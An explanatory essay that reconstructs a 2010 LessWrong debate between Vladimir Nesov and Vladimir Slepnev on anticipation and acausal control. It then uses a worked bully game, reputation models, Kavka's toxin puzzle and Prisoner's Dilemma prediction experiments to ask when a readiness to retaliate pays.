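# Anticipation, Credible Threats and Acausal Control

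## What is the dispute about?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on the choice and partly on how things already stand. Most of the field assumes that a choice matters through its physical effects, as when a driver turns the key and the engine starts. Some writers hold that a choice can also determine facts it does not physically cause, such as what a reliable predictor wrote down about it the day before. Contributors to LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, often worked on that idea around 2010. That year two of them, Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, disagreed about a small part of it. Nesov claimed that people anticipate only what evolution let them control by physical means. Slepnev replied that he anticipates more than that, and gave the example of a person who fights back hard against a bully because it helps to have bullies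 expect it. Nesov answered that Slepnev had confused a threat, which works inside one possible world, with the weights a person gives to possible worlds.

The whole exchange takes up half a dozen short comments, and nearly every noun in it is a technical term.

### Worlds, priors, anticipation and causal control

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. In one possible world you catch the 8:15 train this morning, and in another you miss it and everything that depends on your catching it is different too. Philosophers usually use the term for a whole history, from the first event to the last. Writers on LessWrong often use it for a fixed set of rules that generates a history, much as a computer program generates an output. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when someone talks about controlling a world. A whole history cannot turn out one way or another,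 because how it turns out is part of what it is. But if what the rules describe includes an agent, the history they generate depends on that agent's decision, which the agent does not normally know before making it.

A *prior* is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. Suppose a traveller wakes in a windowless hotel room and thinks there is a one in four chance that it is raining. That is roughly her prior about the weather, and when she sees wet umbrellas in the lobby, she rules out the worlds where it is dry. It is only roughly a prior because she had already learned a lot about weather. A strict prior comes before all such learning, so it has to give some weight, however small, to worlds with quite different laws of physics.

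*Anticipation* here means expecting to undergo an experience oneself, as a patient in the dentist's chair anticipates the needle. It differs from judging that an event will occur somewhere. Anyone can be confident that somebody will win Saturday's lottery without anticipating a win. In ordinary life the two rarely diverge for long, since we mostly care about events that we expect to live through or hear about. They diverge widely when a theory includes many worlds and the person will experience only some of them.

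*Causal control* is making a difference to an outcome through the physical effects of one's act, as when you light a lamp by pressing a switch. It extends only as far as physical influence can travel, so pressing the switch doesn't affect yesterday's weather or a forecast printed last night.

### The exchange

The dispute began in the comments on a LessWrong post about something else, by a user called Unknowns. *A Proof of Occam's Razor* argued that simpler hypotheses must on average get a higher prior probability than complex ones. If a total probability of 1 is spread over an infinite list of rival hypotheses, at most a hundred of them can have a probability of one per cent or more, at most a thousand can have a tenth of a per cent or more, and so on. So if only finitely many hypotheses share each level of complexity, then for any threshold there is a level beyond which every hypothesis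 is less probable than that threshold.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (an identity he confirmed in a comment on Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010)), objected that the argument makes no real use of complexity. He wrote that the proof still works if you replace complexity with any other property, which he called "flubbity", as long as only finitely many hypotheses share each degree of it. He also constructed a measure of flubbity that reverses the order of complexity for the first million levels. An agent whose prior matched this measure would satisfy the theorem and still prefer the more complex hypothesis in every case it was likely to meet.

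Wei Dai, another contributor, took this further. He imagined a creature whose prior gives less weight to hypotheses with more of some property, "foobity". That creature would regard foobity as complexity, and its own version of Occam's razor would seem natural to it. He wrote that we intuitively think we are not such creatures, but he found it odd that nobody could define an objective notion of complexity to support this intuition.

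Slepnev distrusted this line of thought. He replied that arguments that explain our standards by the kind of creature we happen to be are seductive, but predict a less orderly world than the one we see. The most extreme case, he thought, was Nesov's earlier "proof" that evolution explains particle physics, and he was glad that the absurdity heuristic (the habit of rejecting a conclusion because it sounds absurd) had stopped the argument there. Nesov had expressed doubts about the idea when he first aired it. Wei Dai had read the original comment without understanding it and asked for an explanation. Slepnev answered that, on Nesov's argument, particle physics is the way it is because you only care about the worlds where it is that way.

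Nesov then corrected the summary, admitting that he had muddled the same point in his earlier comments. He wrote that what we anticipate is not necessarily linked to what we care about. We find particle physics to be as it is because we anticipate worlds where it is that way, but we may well care about other worlds where it is not. He argued that anticipation concerns what we can control, as far as evolution could discover that from this world's past. Because evolution works causally, we do not anticipate acausal control, which is control that does not run through physical effects, but we can still care about it. Nesov concluded that anticipation is not fundamental to decision theory. He compared it to hunger, which people feel and science can describe accurately, but which is not a guide to what is good.

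Slepnev answered that he did anticipate acausal control, "to a degree". He had a draft post called "Taking UDT Seriously". UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior, without first discarding the worlds that observation has ruled out. The bully example came from that draft. Slepnev wrote that if a bully attacks you, you should try to do as much damage as possible and disregard the harm to yourself, because you benefit if others predict that you are that kind of person. He seemed partly serious and partly appalled, and called the theory "seriously scary" when applied to daily life.

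Nesov objected to what the advice was supposed to be an example of, not to the advice itself. He replied that you control the bully by giving him reason to expect retaliation, and that all of this happens within a single possible world. Anticipation is instead about assigning probability to the set of possible worlds. He used *acausal control* to mean controlling one possible world from another, which nobody does by standing up to a bully.

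Slepnev conceded the point about terminology. He admitted that he could not keep the new terms straight and used "acausal" informally for every kind of winning behaviour that causal decision theory does not seem to recommend from the agent's narrow point of view. (Causal decision theory holds that an agent should rank its acts by what they can be expected to cause.) Nesov replied that "correct" usage was too strong a term, since it was mostly just him pushing for a standard based on how people seemed to have used the words before. The exchange ended there, but about nine years later Wei Dai returned to the thread and objected that the bully example does not follow from updateless decision theory, at least not for human beings.

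These are forum comments of a few sentences each, and no editor or referee reviewed them. Nesov and Slepnev knew each other's thinking from many emails, so they could leave out steps that an outsider needs. Neither wrote out a full argument in the thread, and much of the work is supplying one.

### Nesov's three kinds of control

Nesov's reply uses his own terms for one general notion and two special cases of it. The general notion, *logical control*, means settling a fact because it follows logically from what one decides, whether or not the act causes it. Suppose a friend can reproduce your reasoning exactly and has already written down what you will order at dinner tonight. If you decide on the soup, it follows that she wrote "soup", even though your order did not cause her to write it. If your reasoning had led to the fish, she would have written "fish". Nesov put no limit on what an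 agent might control in this way, and suggested that a decision could in principle help to settle the combined value of all possible worlds, or of all mathematical structures.

*Ambient control* is logical control over how the agent's own possible world turns out. Nesov coined the term in September 2010 and chose the word "ambient" because such an agent can potentially act from anywhere that some feature of the world follows from its decision, rather than from one location. In the dinner example, it acts through both the order at the table and the note in the friend's pocket. Nesov must have meant "possible world" in the sense of a set of rules, since only a world in that sense can turn out one way or another.

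*Acausal control*, in Nesov's narrow sense, is logical control of one possible world from another. Suppose that a coin has landed tails and you must decide whether to do somebody a costly favour. In the world where the coin landed heads, someone rewards or punishes you according to a correct prediction of what you would have decided after tails. Your decision in the tails world therefore helps to settle what happens in the heads world. *Ambient Decision Theory*, a wiki entry by Nesov and other contributors on the decision theory that grew out of this work, makes the same distinction. It presents ambient control as one aspect of updateless decision theory. It treats as a separate aspect the theory's warning against "updating away" things that one can still control acausally, meaning ignoring worlds merely because observation has excluded them.

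Most people who use the word "acausal" do not follow Nesov in this. The wiki entry *Acausal Trade* applies it to two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they may have no way to communicate or affect each other. The entry traces the idea to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot talk must each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two such players share a world and may even sit in neighbouring rooms, so Nesov would call any logical control they have over each other's choice ambient, while most people would call it acausal. Nesov's narrower sense is preferable because it separates these cases from those in which the agents do not share a world. This report uses "acausal control" in that sense unless a writer plainly means the wider one.

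Slepnev uses "acausal" still more broadly. One of his two examples is taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in that box if and only if it foresaw that you would leave behind the thousand dollars in an open one. The other is being ready to fight "in order to release yet-undiscovered pheromones or something". The second example is a joke, but it shows that his use of the term includes some cases that involve no departure from ordinary causation. If readiness to fight gave off a scent that deterred the bully, every step in the process would be physical. Causal decision theory would miss the benefit only if it were applied to the punch, which comes too late to deter anyone, and not to the earlier state of being ready to throw it.

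### What the exchange runs together

Under the terminology lie three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

The dispute is about what anticipation tracks, which is partly a question about human psychology and how it evolved, and partly about whether we should trust the anticipations we evolved to have. Nesov described anticipation in two ways within a few comments, first saying that it is about what we can control, then that it is all about assigning probability to possible worlds. These descriptions are compatible if evolution set the weights we give to possible worlds according to where our ancestors' actions could make a difference, but that is a substantial claim, and he did not argue for it in the thread. Slepnev's evidence for the other side was a report about himself.

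A threat is credible when its target has reason to believe that the person making it would carry it out. A bully may have that reason because he has seen you fight before, heard about it, or can read your face. None of this requires a second possible world, and it may not require logical control either. It does raise a difficulty familiar to game theorists, which is that once deterrence has failed, fighting back often brings only losses. Whether people should be ready to fight anyway depends on how well bullies predict them and how much they would lose by fighting. One can have a firm opinion about that without any view on what people anticipate.

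Broadly, Nesov accused Slepnev of confusing control over what happens in a possible world with how probable that world is. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a thirty per cent chance of a rail strike tomorrow. By deciding to drive, she settles how she will get to work whether or not there is a strike, but she doesn't make a strike any less likely. The distinction is easy to see here because the strike doesn't depend on her. It is harder to see when she is uncertain about a prediction of her own decision, because settling the decision then also changes what she should believe about the prediction.

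Slepnev answers a claim about anticipation with an example about threats, the bully, and Nesov replies by distinguishing control from probability. That is why the two seem to talk past each other, and why Slepnev's concession settled less than it appears to. Slepnev agreed that he had used "acausal" loosely, but he did not take back his report that he anticipates the benefits of being someone whom bullies expect to fight. Nesov had denied only that we anticipate acausal control, on the grounds that evolution is causal. He never said in the thread whether this reason also counts against anticipating the results of ambient control, which the bully example would involve if the bully is a good enough predictor.

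## How does a threat become credible?

Slepnev's advice works only if bullies expect their victims to follow it. Bullies have some reason to doubt that they will, since fighting back after an attack usually gets the victim hurt more. A small game with invented numbers shows how serious this problem is.

### The bully game

A bully and a victim meet once, with nobody watching. The bully either attacks or leaves her alone, and if he attacks, she either submits or hits back. Higher numbers are better.

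| What happens | Bully gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| He attacks and she submits | 4 | −10 |
| He attacks and she hits back | −6 | −16 |

Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, which means starting with the last move and working back to the first. After an attack, the victim gets −10 if she submits and −16 if she hits back, so she submits. The bully can work this out, so he expects 4 from attacking and 0 from leaving her alone, and he attacks. If she warns him that she will hit back, the warning changes none of these payoffs, so he has no reason to believe it.

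Another pair of strategies also looks stable. She plans to hit back, and he leaves her alone. He would lose by attacking, and she would gain nothing by dropping her plan, since he never attacks. This makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. But it depends on her plan to hit back, which she would not carry out if he attacked. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such cases by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be played as a game in its own right, including parts that play never reaches. The part that begins after an attack is a subgame, and hitting back is not her best move there. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, he attacks and she submits. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept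 in a 1965 paper. According to the reference site Econlib, he later wrote that he had not suspected how often people would quote the paper, almost always for that definition.

The bully in this argument is certain of what she will do. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should instead assign a subjective probability to every later choice and work backwards from those. If the bully thinks she will hit back with probability *p*, he expects an attack to bring him 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 0.4, so he then does better to leave her alone. In general, the threshold is his possible gain divided by the sum of his possible gain and loss. If he stood to lose 96 instead of 6, a chance of just over four per cent would be enough to deter him. The philosopher Gregory Kavka relies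 on the same fact in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, observing that a nuclear attacker has so much to lose that even a small chance of retaliation makes aggression a bad choice.

As Kavka (1978) put it in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, deterrence depends only on what a potential wrongdoer, such as the bully, believes about the prospect of retaliation. A bluff works as well as a sincere threat if he believes it, and being ready to fight doesn't deter him unless he knows about it.

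A threat is credible when the person making it would prefer to carry it out if the time came. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, rejects the common claim that a threat is credible when it would hurt the target more than the person making it, and the bully game can show why. Suppose that submitting would bring the victim −20 instead of −10. A fight would still leave her on −16 and the bully on −6, but her threat to fight would be credible because, once he has attacked, she prefers fighting to submitting.

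### Binding oneself

The victim can change what she will want to do after an attack. Suppose she bets a friend that she will never submit to a bully, for a stake that is worth 7 to her. Submitting now brings her −17 and hitting back still brings −16, so she would hit back. If the bully hears about the bet, he can work out what she will prefer. His estimate of the chance that she will hit back rises above 0.4, and he leaves her alone, so she never has to fight or pay the stake. If he does not hear about it, he attacks, she fights, and she ends up 6 worse off than she would have been without the bet.

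The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-binding central to the study of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows that the army will have to fight. The victim does something similar if she lets the bully see her lock the only gate out of the yard. Both acts remove an option, whereas the bet only made one more expensive.

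She can also hand the decision to somebody else. Kavka notes that theorists of conflict had considered two sorts of agent, people known to be strongly motivated to punish the offence and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. If the victim's older brother enjoys fights and the bully knows that he will deal with any attack, his preferences matter rather than hers. A machine has no preferences to appeal to, so the bully needs only to know that it exists and works. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds such a machine but has not yet told anyone about it when the American bombers set off. Kavka added a third agent, the defender's own future self, altered beforehand so that it will be willing to retaliate.

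The victim can deter the bully with a risk of retaliation rather than a certainty. Slantchev's notes list the manipulation of risk as a way to acquire credibility, alongside reducing one's freedom of action and changing future payoffs. If she gives an attack an even chance of turning into a fight, whether she wants one or not, the bully expects −1 from attacking and stays away. Such a risk may be easier to arrange and to believe than a promise to fight every time.

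### Reputation

Hitting back may be worthwhile if other bullies are watching. The victim loses 6 now but avoids losing 10 each time it deters a later bully. Backward induction gives an awkward result here too. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store whose competitors decide one after another whether to enter its markets. The standard version has twenty towns, each with one possible competitor. The chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it shares the market with an entrant, and 0 where it fights a price war, which also leaves the entrant worse off than if it had stayed out.

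Reasoning backwards from the last town implies that the chain will share in every town, so all twenty competitors will enter. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not affect what happens in the twentieth, and the chain will share in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the early entrants to deter the rest. Even if it had to fight in eleven towns, it would earn 45 from the nine left undisturbed, compared with 40 from sharing all twenty. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people really do.

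Two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* offered another solution. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) kept the players fully rational and added a small uncertainty about their payoffs. The same reasoning applies to the bully game. Suppose that two bullies confront the victim in turn, and the second knows what happened to the first. Both think there is a one in five chance that the victim is a born fighter, who would rather hit back than submit. That chance is too low to protect her in a single meeting.

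With two meetings, however, an ordinary victim has a reason to imitate a fighter, because if she submitted to the first bully, the second would know she was ordinary. If she always fought back, the second bully would learn nothing from a fight and would attack anyway. In equilibrium she fights back against the first bully with probability 0.375. He therefore faces retaliation with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, and he stays away. If he did attack and she fought, the second bully would raise his estimate that she is a fighter to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At that estimate he expects to gain nothing whether he attacks or not, and he leaves her alone with probability 0.6. An ordinary victim then expects fighting the first bully to spare her a loss of 6 later, which equals what she loses by fighting now.

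The effect is stronger when the series is longer. With *n* bullies left, the next one stays away if the chance that she is a born fighter is above 0.4 to the power *n*. For five bullies, that threshold is about one in a hundred. She loses this protection towards the end of the series. If the first of two bullies stays away, the second has learned nothing about her. He still puts the chance at one in five, which is below the threshold of 0.4 for a single bully, so he attacks.

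Milgrom and Roberts (1982) showed that it can be rational for a firm to undercut early entrants at a loss, because the resulting reputation keeps later ones away. They were responding to the view that firms have little reason to do this, since it is expensive and unlikely to drive the rival out. In all these models, the benefit reaches the victim or the firm through ordinary causes. Someone sees or hears about the fight, raises his estimate of the chance that he would face one too, and goes elsewhere. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend hitting back when observers' later choices matter to the victim or firm, and in such cases Slepnev's advice doesn't need an updateless theory.

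### Anger

Most people who hit back do so out of anger, not because they have worked out equilibrium probabilities. The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that emotions act as commitment devices. Jack Hirshleifer had connected emotions with commitment a year earlier in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's proposal as saying that anger prompts people to punish a cheat even when a dispassionate calculation shows that doing so would leave them worse off. In the bully game, suppose that an attack makes the victim so angry that hitting back gives her satisfaction worth 7. Fighting then brings her −9 and submitting −10, so she fights. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* formalises this idea for games with the same structure, in which one player moves and the other observes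 and reacts. In its theory, an angry player may give up material gains to punish.

The same device can support promises. An article in Prospect retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but once she is free, she will lose nothing by breaking her word. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could expose the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, and the article agrees with Frank that emotions usually solve such problems in real life. Here, guilt would make her promise credible if the kidnapper could tell that she was the kind of person who would feel it.

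That condition applies to anger as well. The bully has to expect her rage before he attacks, and he may see it in her face. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment on this using an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and the responder can accept or leave both with nothing. Proposers read a written threat from the responder and watched a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. When the responder demanded 70 per cent of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When the responder demanded an even split, a threat that was already believable, the face made no difference. This fits the idea that an angry face works by raising the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder will carry out the threat, when that estimate would otherwise be too low. The experiment measured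 only how proposers responded, so it doesn't show whether angry people carry out such threats more often.

Words may also help make a threat credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which spoken threats interact with beliefs and emotions, and finds that they can have a large effect where standard analysis predicts none. For example, a victim who has given a clear warning may expect to be left alone, and be angrier if she isn't. A bully who knows this has some reason to take the warning seriously.

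*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critical review of Frank's theory, argues that the theory depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which other theorists have severely criticised. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with other constrained maximisers even when breaking them would bring more. The objection seems strongest if Frank's angry person acts against her own preferences. If anger changes what she wants, as it did in the numbers above, then hitting back is her best move at that moment, though it would not be for a calm victim with no taste for revenge. Ordinary game theory can then explain why the angry person hits back.

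### Can it be rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Suppose the victim is calm, will never meet another bully, and has no way to bind herself to hitting back. The bully is shrewd and knows her well, so he would see through a bluff. If she really intends to hit back, he will very probably notice and leave her alone. Kavka's book sets out three claims about cases like this, which are each plausible but cannot all be true. First, hitting back would be irrational, because it does more harm than good. Second, intending to hit back is rational, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack. Third, it is irrational to intend something that would be irrational to do.

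Kavka had first raised the problem in 1978 as a moral one, about a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending a retaliation that would kill millions of innocent people. He argued that it could be right to form that intention and wrong to act on it. Revenge might be rational for a government that cared nothing for foreigners, but it would still be wrong. To isolate the rational problem, Kavka stipulates that the person making the threat has no interest in revenge for its own sake.

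In a 1984 paper, Gauthier kept the claims about intention and gave up the claim that retaliation is irrational. He accepted that once deterrence has failed, retaliating does more harm than good by the retaliator's own values. But he held that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kavka instead gave up this link between intending and doing, and David Lewis took a similar position on the moral problem in *Devil's Bargains* (1984). Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), agreed with Gauthier about the link, holding that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. But the link also allows the reverse inference, from an immoral act to an immoral intention, and according to Kavka, Dworkin himself concluded that a country may not intend an immoral retaliation.

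Gauthier argues that if retaliation were irrational, rational agents could not form the intentions they need for deterrence. Kavka accepts most of this. He says a fully rational victim cannot intend to act against the balance of her reasons, but she can expose herself to influences that will make her less rational. He suggests that reading Gauthier might have this effect. Gauthier objects that we would then have to call the same person both rational and irrational. Kavka sees nothing incoherent in that, since she is rational when she sets out to change herself and irrational later if she retaliates.

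Gauthier also holds that a rational agent assesses whole plans and judges each act by the plan it belongs to. Kavka agrees that plans save effort and help people cooperate. But we also expect a sensible person to revise a plan when the stakes are high and she learns something important, such as that the attack her threat was supposed to prevent has happened. This seems right about the single act of carrying out the threat. Anyone who feels otherwise may be thinking of repeated encounters, where carrying out a threat protects one's credibility. Kavka warns against applying that intuition to a case that excludes repeated encounters.

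Kavka's most direct counterexample, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), involves no threat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your bank hours before you are due to drink. You are free to change your mind after that, but you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink. Kavka thinks it would plainly be irrational to drink once you have the money. Knowing this, you will find it very hard to form the intention, however much you want to, because intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. Like the calm victim, you have good reason to form an intention but no good reason to carry it out.

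Gauthier could reply that people who would drink end up richer than people who would not. He argued similarly about deterrence, saying that rational agents would do better if retaliation were rational. Kavka answers with another billionaire, who gives fortunes to everyone with some irrational trait. The gift makes the trait worth acquiring but doesn't make it rational. This comparison is not quite fair to Gauthier, because that billionaire rewards the trait regardless of what it leads people to do, while the bully leaves the victim alone because of what he expects her to do.

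Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which he acknowledged departs significantly from the earlier paper in places, he held that it is rational to honour an assurance one had good reason to give, but no longer that it is rational to carry out a failed threat. The bully game shows why it is harder to justify carrying out threats than keeping promises. Someone who keeps a costly promise may still be better off than if she had never made it, because the promise has already brought her something. A victim who carries out a failed threat ends up with −16, when she would have had −10 without the threat. The wider argument about rational dispositions continued, and Parfit opened *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) by saying that he had once tried to refute Gauthier, had not convinced him, and would try again.

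Kavka has the stronger argument about a single act of retaliation, provided that the bully responds to an intention the victim could later abandon. The toxin puzzle depends on the same gap between intention and action, since the scanner detects what you intend at midnight, not what you do the next afternoon. If the bully could foresee the act itself, he would know whether the victim would back down when attacked, however firmly she intended to fight. Only a victim who really would hit back would be safe from him, so she has a reason to become such a person while there is still time. Whether she also has a reason to hit back after he has attacked, when the threat has failed in this world at least, depends on whether her decision can determine what he foresaw.

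## When does readiness to retaliate pay?

If a bully could foresee exactly how each victim would respond, he would leave alone everyone who was going to fight. Real bullies make mistakes, and when one attacks a person who is ready to fight, she suffers both the attack and the fight. Slepnev's advice to do maximum damage "while disregarding any harm to yourself" takes no account of this. Readiness to fight protects her through the bully's prediction, so whether it is worth the risk depends on how closely that prediction follows what she would really do.

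Wei Dai doubted that the bully's prediction follows the victim's decision closely enough for UDT to support the advice. The theory originally assumed an agent with access to its own source code, the program that fixes how it behaves, and he noted that nobody had really formulated a version for humans. He thought a bully would be only slightly more likely to predict heavy damage if the victim tries to cause it than if she does not, since he cannot see her source code and is not very good at simulating or predicting her decisions. He also thought the victim would be taking a serious risk, because if the bully attacks anyway and she does as much damage as she can, she may face arrest, a lawsuit, disciplinary action or further retaliation. Wei Dai added that he sometimes saw overly enthusiastic applications of UDT and, as the person most associated with the theory, felt obliged to push against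 them.

Even if this objection is correct, readiness to fight would still be worthwhile if it changed the bully's prediction enough, so the question is how large that change must be.

### How well must the bully read people?

Let *H* be the harm that an attack does to someone who submits, and *C* the extra cost of retaliating. Suppose that bullies attack a proportion *r* of the people who would retaliate and a proportion *s* of those who would not. Someone who is ready to retaliate then expects to lose *r*(*H* + *C*) in each encounter, and someone who would submit expects to lose *sH*. Readiness pays when the first amount is smaller, which is the same as saying that

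*H*(*s* − *r*) > *Cr*.

The left side is the harm readiness prevents by making attacks rarer, and the right side is the loss from retaliating against the attacks that still happen.

In the bully game, *H* is 10 and *C* is 6. Suppose that bullies attack 50 per cent of the people who would submit and 45 per cent of those who would fight. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side 2.7, so readiness to retaliate leaves a person worse off. A fighter expects to lose 7.2 in each encounter, while a person who submits expects to lose 5. The fighter would break even if bullies attacked about 31 per cent of those who would fight, which is five eighths of the rate for people who submit.

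Suppose that a bully attacks everyone he reads as passive and no one else, and that he reads fighters and non-fighters correctly with the same probability, *q*. He then attacks a proportion *q* of the people who would submit and, by mistake, a proportion 1 − *q* of the fighters. Readiness pays when 10*q* is greater than 16(1 − *q*), so he must read people correctly more than 61.5 per cent of the time. That is not far above the 50 per cent he would achieve by tossing a coin, but the required accuracy, which in general is (*H* + *C*)/(2*H* + *C*), rises with the cost of retaliating.

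| Extra cost of retaliating, when the attack itself costs 10 | Accuracy above which readiness pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 61.5% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 83.3% |
| 180 | 95% |

Someone who disregards any harm to herself puts no limit on *C*, and as *C* grows, the required accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If the bully never misreads a fighter, *r* is zero, and the size of *C* makes no difference because the fighter never suffers it. Slepnev's advice is therefore sound against an infallible predictor, but following it can be very harmful against a bully who is right four times out of five.

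If a victim can do more damage, even a small chance of retaliation may deter a bully. But if he cannot tell who is dangerous, he will avoid everybody, including the people who would have submitted. Both attack rates fall, and the gap between them stays small. A few ferocious people may then make everyone around them safer, while only they, among the potential victims, are hurt in the fights that still occur.

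### Experiments on reading strangers

Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested how well people can predict each other's choices in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Robert Frank's account of anger as a commitment device requires that others can recognise it. In 1993 he ran a classic prediction experiment with Gilovich and Regan. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let each group talk for half an hour. The participants knew that the game would follow and could make promises about it, which nobody would enforce. Each then played against the other two and predicted their choices. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

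Announcing the game beforehand makes the experiment a better model of the bully's problem. A player who plans to defect then has a reason to pretend to be a cooperator, just as a victim who would submit has a reason to look dangerous.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three further studies on this pattern and pooled them with the three earlier ones they knew of, by Frank's group, Brosig (2002) and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator divided by the odds that he predicts it when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means his predictions are unrelated to what the other person does. The table gives the ratios they calculated for Brosig's data, for their own data, and for all six studies together.

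| Study | People | Predictions | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
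| All six pooled | 702 | 1,368 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The results vary more than chance would explain, and study 1, which had the largest groups, found no ability to predict. In study 3, which found the greatest ability, a player's choice was more likely to affect how others treated him later. Without study 3, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues also left out players who had openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them. Bullies probably believe people who say they will submit for the same reason, that nobody gains by saying it falsely. A threat to fight back is more like a promise to cooperate, because people make both whether or not they mean them.

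If a predictor is equally accurate with cooperators and defectors, the pooled odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of just under 60 per cent, with an interval from about 54 to 65 per cent. In the bully game, readiness to retaliate becomes advantageous once the bully predicts victims with 61.5 per cent accuracy, which is slightly above the pooled estimate but within its interval.

The result also depends on how selective the bully is. If the odds ratio stays at 2.19 and he attacks only a fifth of the people who would submit, he attacks about a tenth of the fighters. Readiness then pays, because fighters expect to lose 1.6 and the others 2. If he attacks four fifths of those who would submit, he attacks about 65 per cent of the fighters, who expect to lose 10.3 while the others expect to lose 8. However selective he is, people who would submit can never be more than 2.19 times as likely to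 be attacked as fighters are. Readiness therefore cannot pay once retaliating costs more than about 12 on top of the 10 lost in the attack. Even at the upper end of the interval, that limit is only about 26. If people can read fighters about as well as they read cooperators, a moderate readiness to fight may pay against a selective bully, but Wei Dai is right about the kind that risks arrest.

People may be worse at judging whether strangers will cooperate when nobody has told them that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, recruited 105 people on an American campus for a study of small talk. Groups of three strangers of the same sex talked for ten minutes before learning that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players cooperated in 66 per cent of their decisions. They then guessed whether each of the other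 two had cooperated with them, and were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance. If they had guessed cooperation every time, they would have been right 136 times.

The proportion of correct guesses can mislead. If two thirds of potential victims would submit, a bully who assumes that everyone will submit is right two thirds of the time, which is above the 61.5 per cent threshold. But he attacks fighters as often as anyone else, so they gain nothing by being ready to fight. The threshold applies only to a bully who recognises fighters as reliably as he recognises people who would submit.

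The players in the small-talk experiment seem to have judged others largely by themselves. In 177 of 204 cases, a player expected the other person to make the same choice he had just made towards that person. Manson and colleagues suggest that people may have adjusted their guesses to fit decisions they had already made, or may assume that others resemble them. A bully who reasoned like this would expect much the same response from everyone, so he would attack fighters and non-fighters at nearly equal rates.

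The same researchers showed recordings of the conversations to people who had not taken part, and these viewers did not guess the choices significantly better than chance. One group of 35 knew before watching that they would have to guess, which is perhaps closest to the position of a bully sizing up somebody who doesn't know he is watching. They got 213 of 411 right, when chance would have given about 207. Another 70 viewers, who learned about the game only after watching, got 228 of 409 right against an expected 210, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Earlier work had identified crossed arms, leaning back and touching one's hands or face as signs of untrustworthiness, but people who did these things more often were no more likely to defect.

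Predictors can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports an unexpected result: when people could choose whom to play with, they more often rejected those who intended to cooperate than those who intended to defect. If bullies misread fighters in the same way, they would attack fighters more often than they attack people who submit, so readiness to retaliate would bring more attacks as well as more harmful ones.

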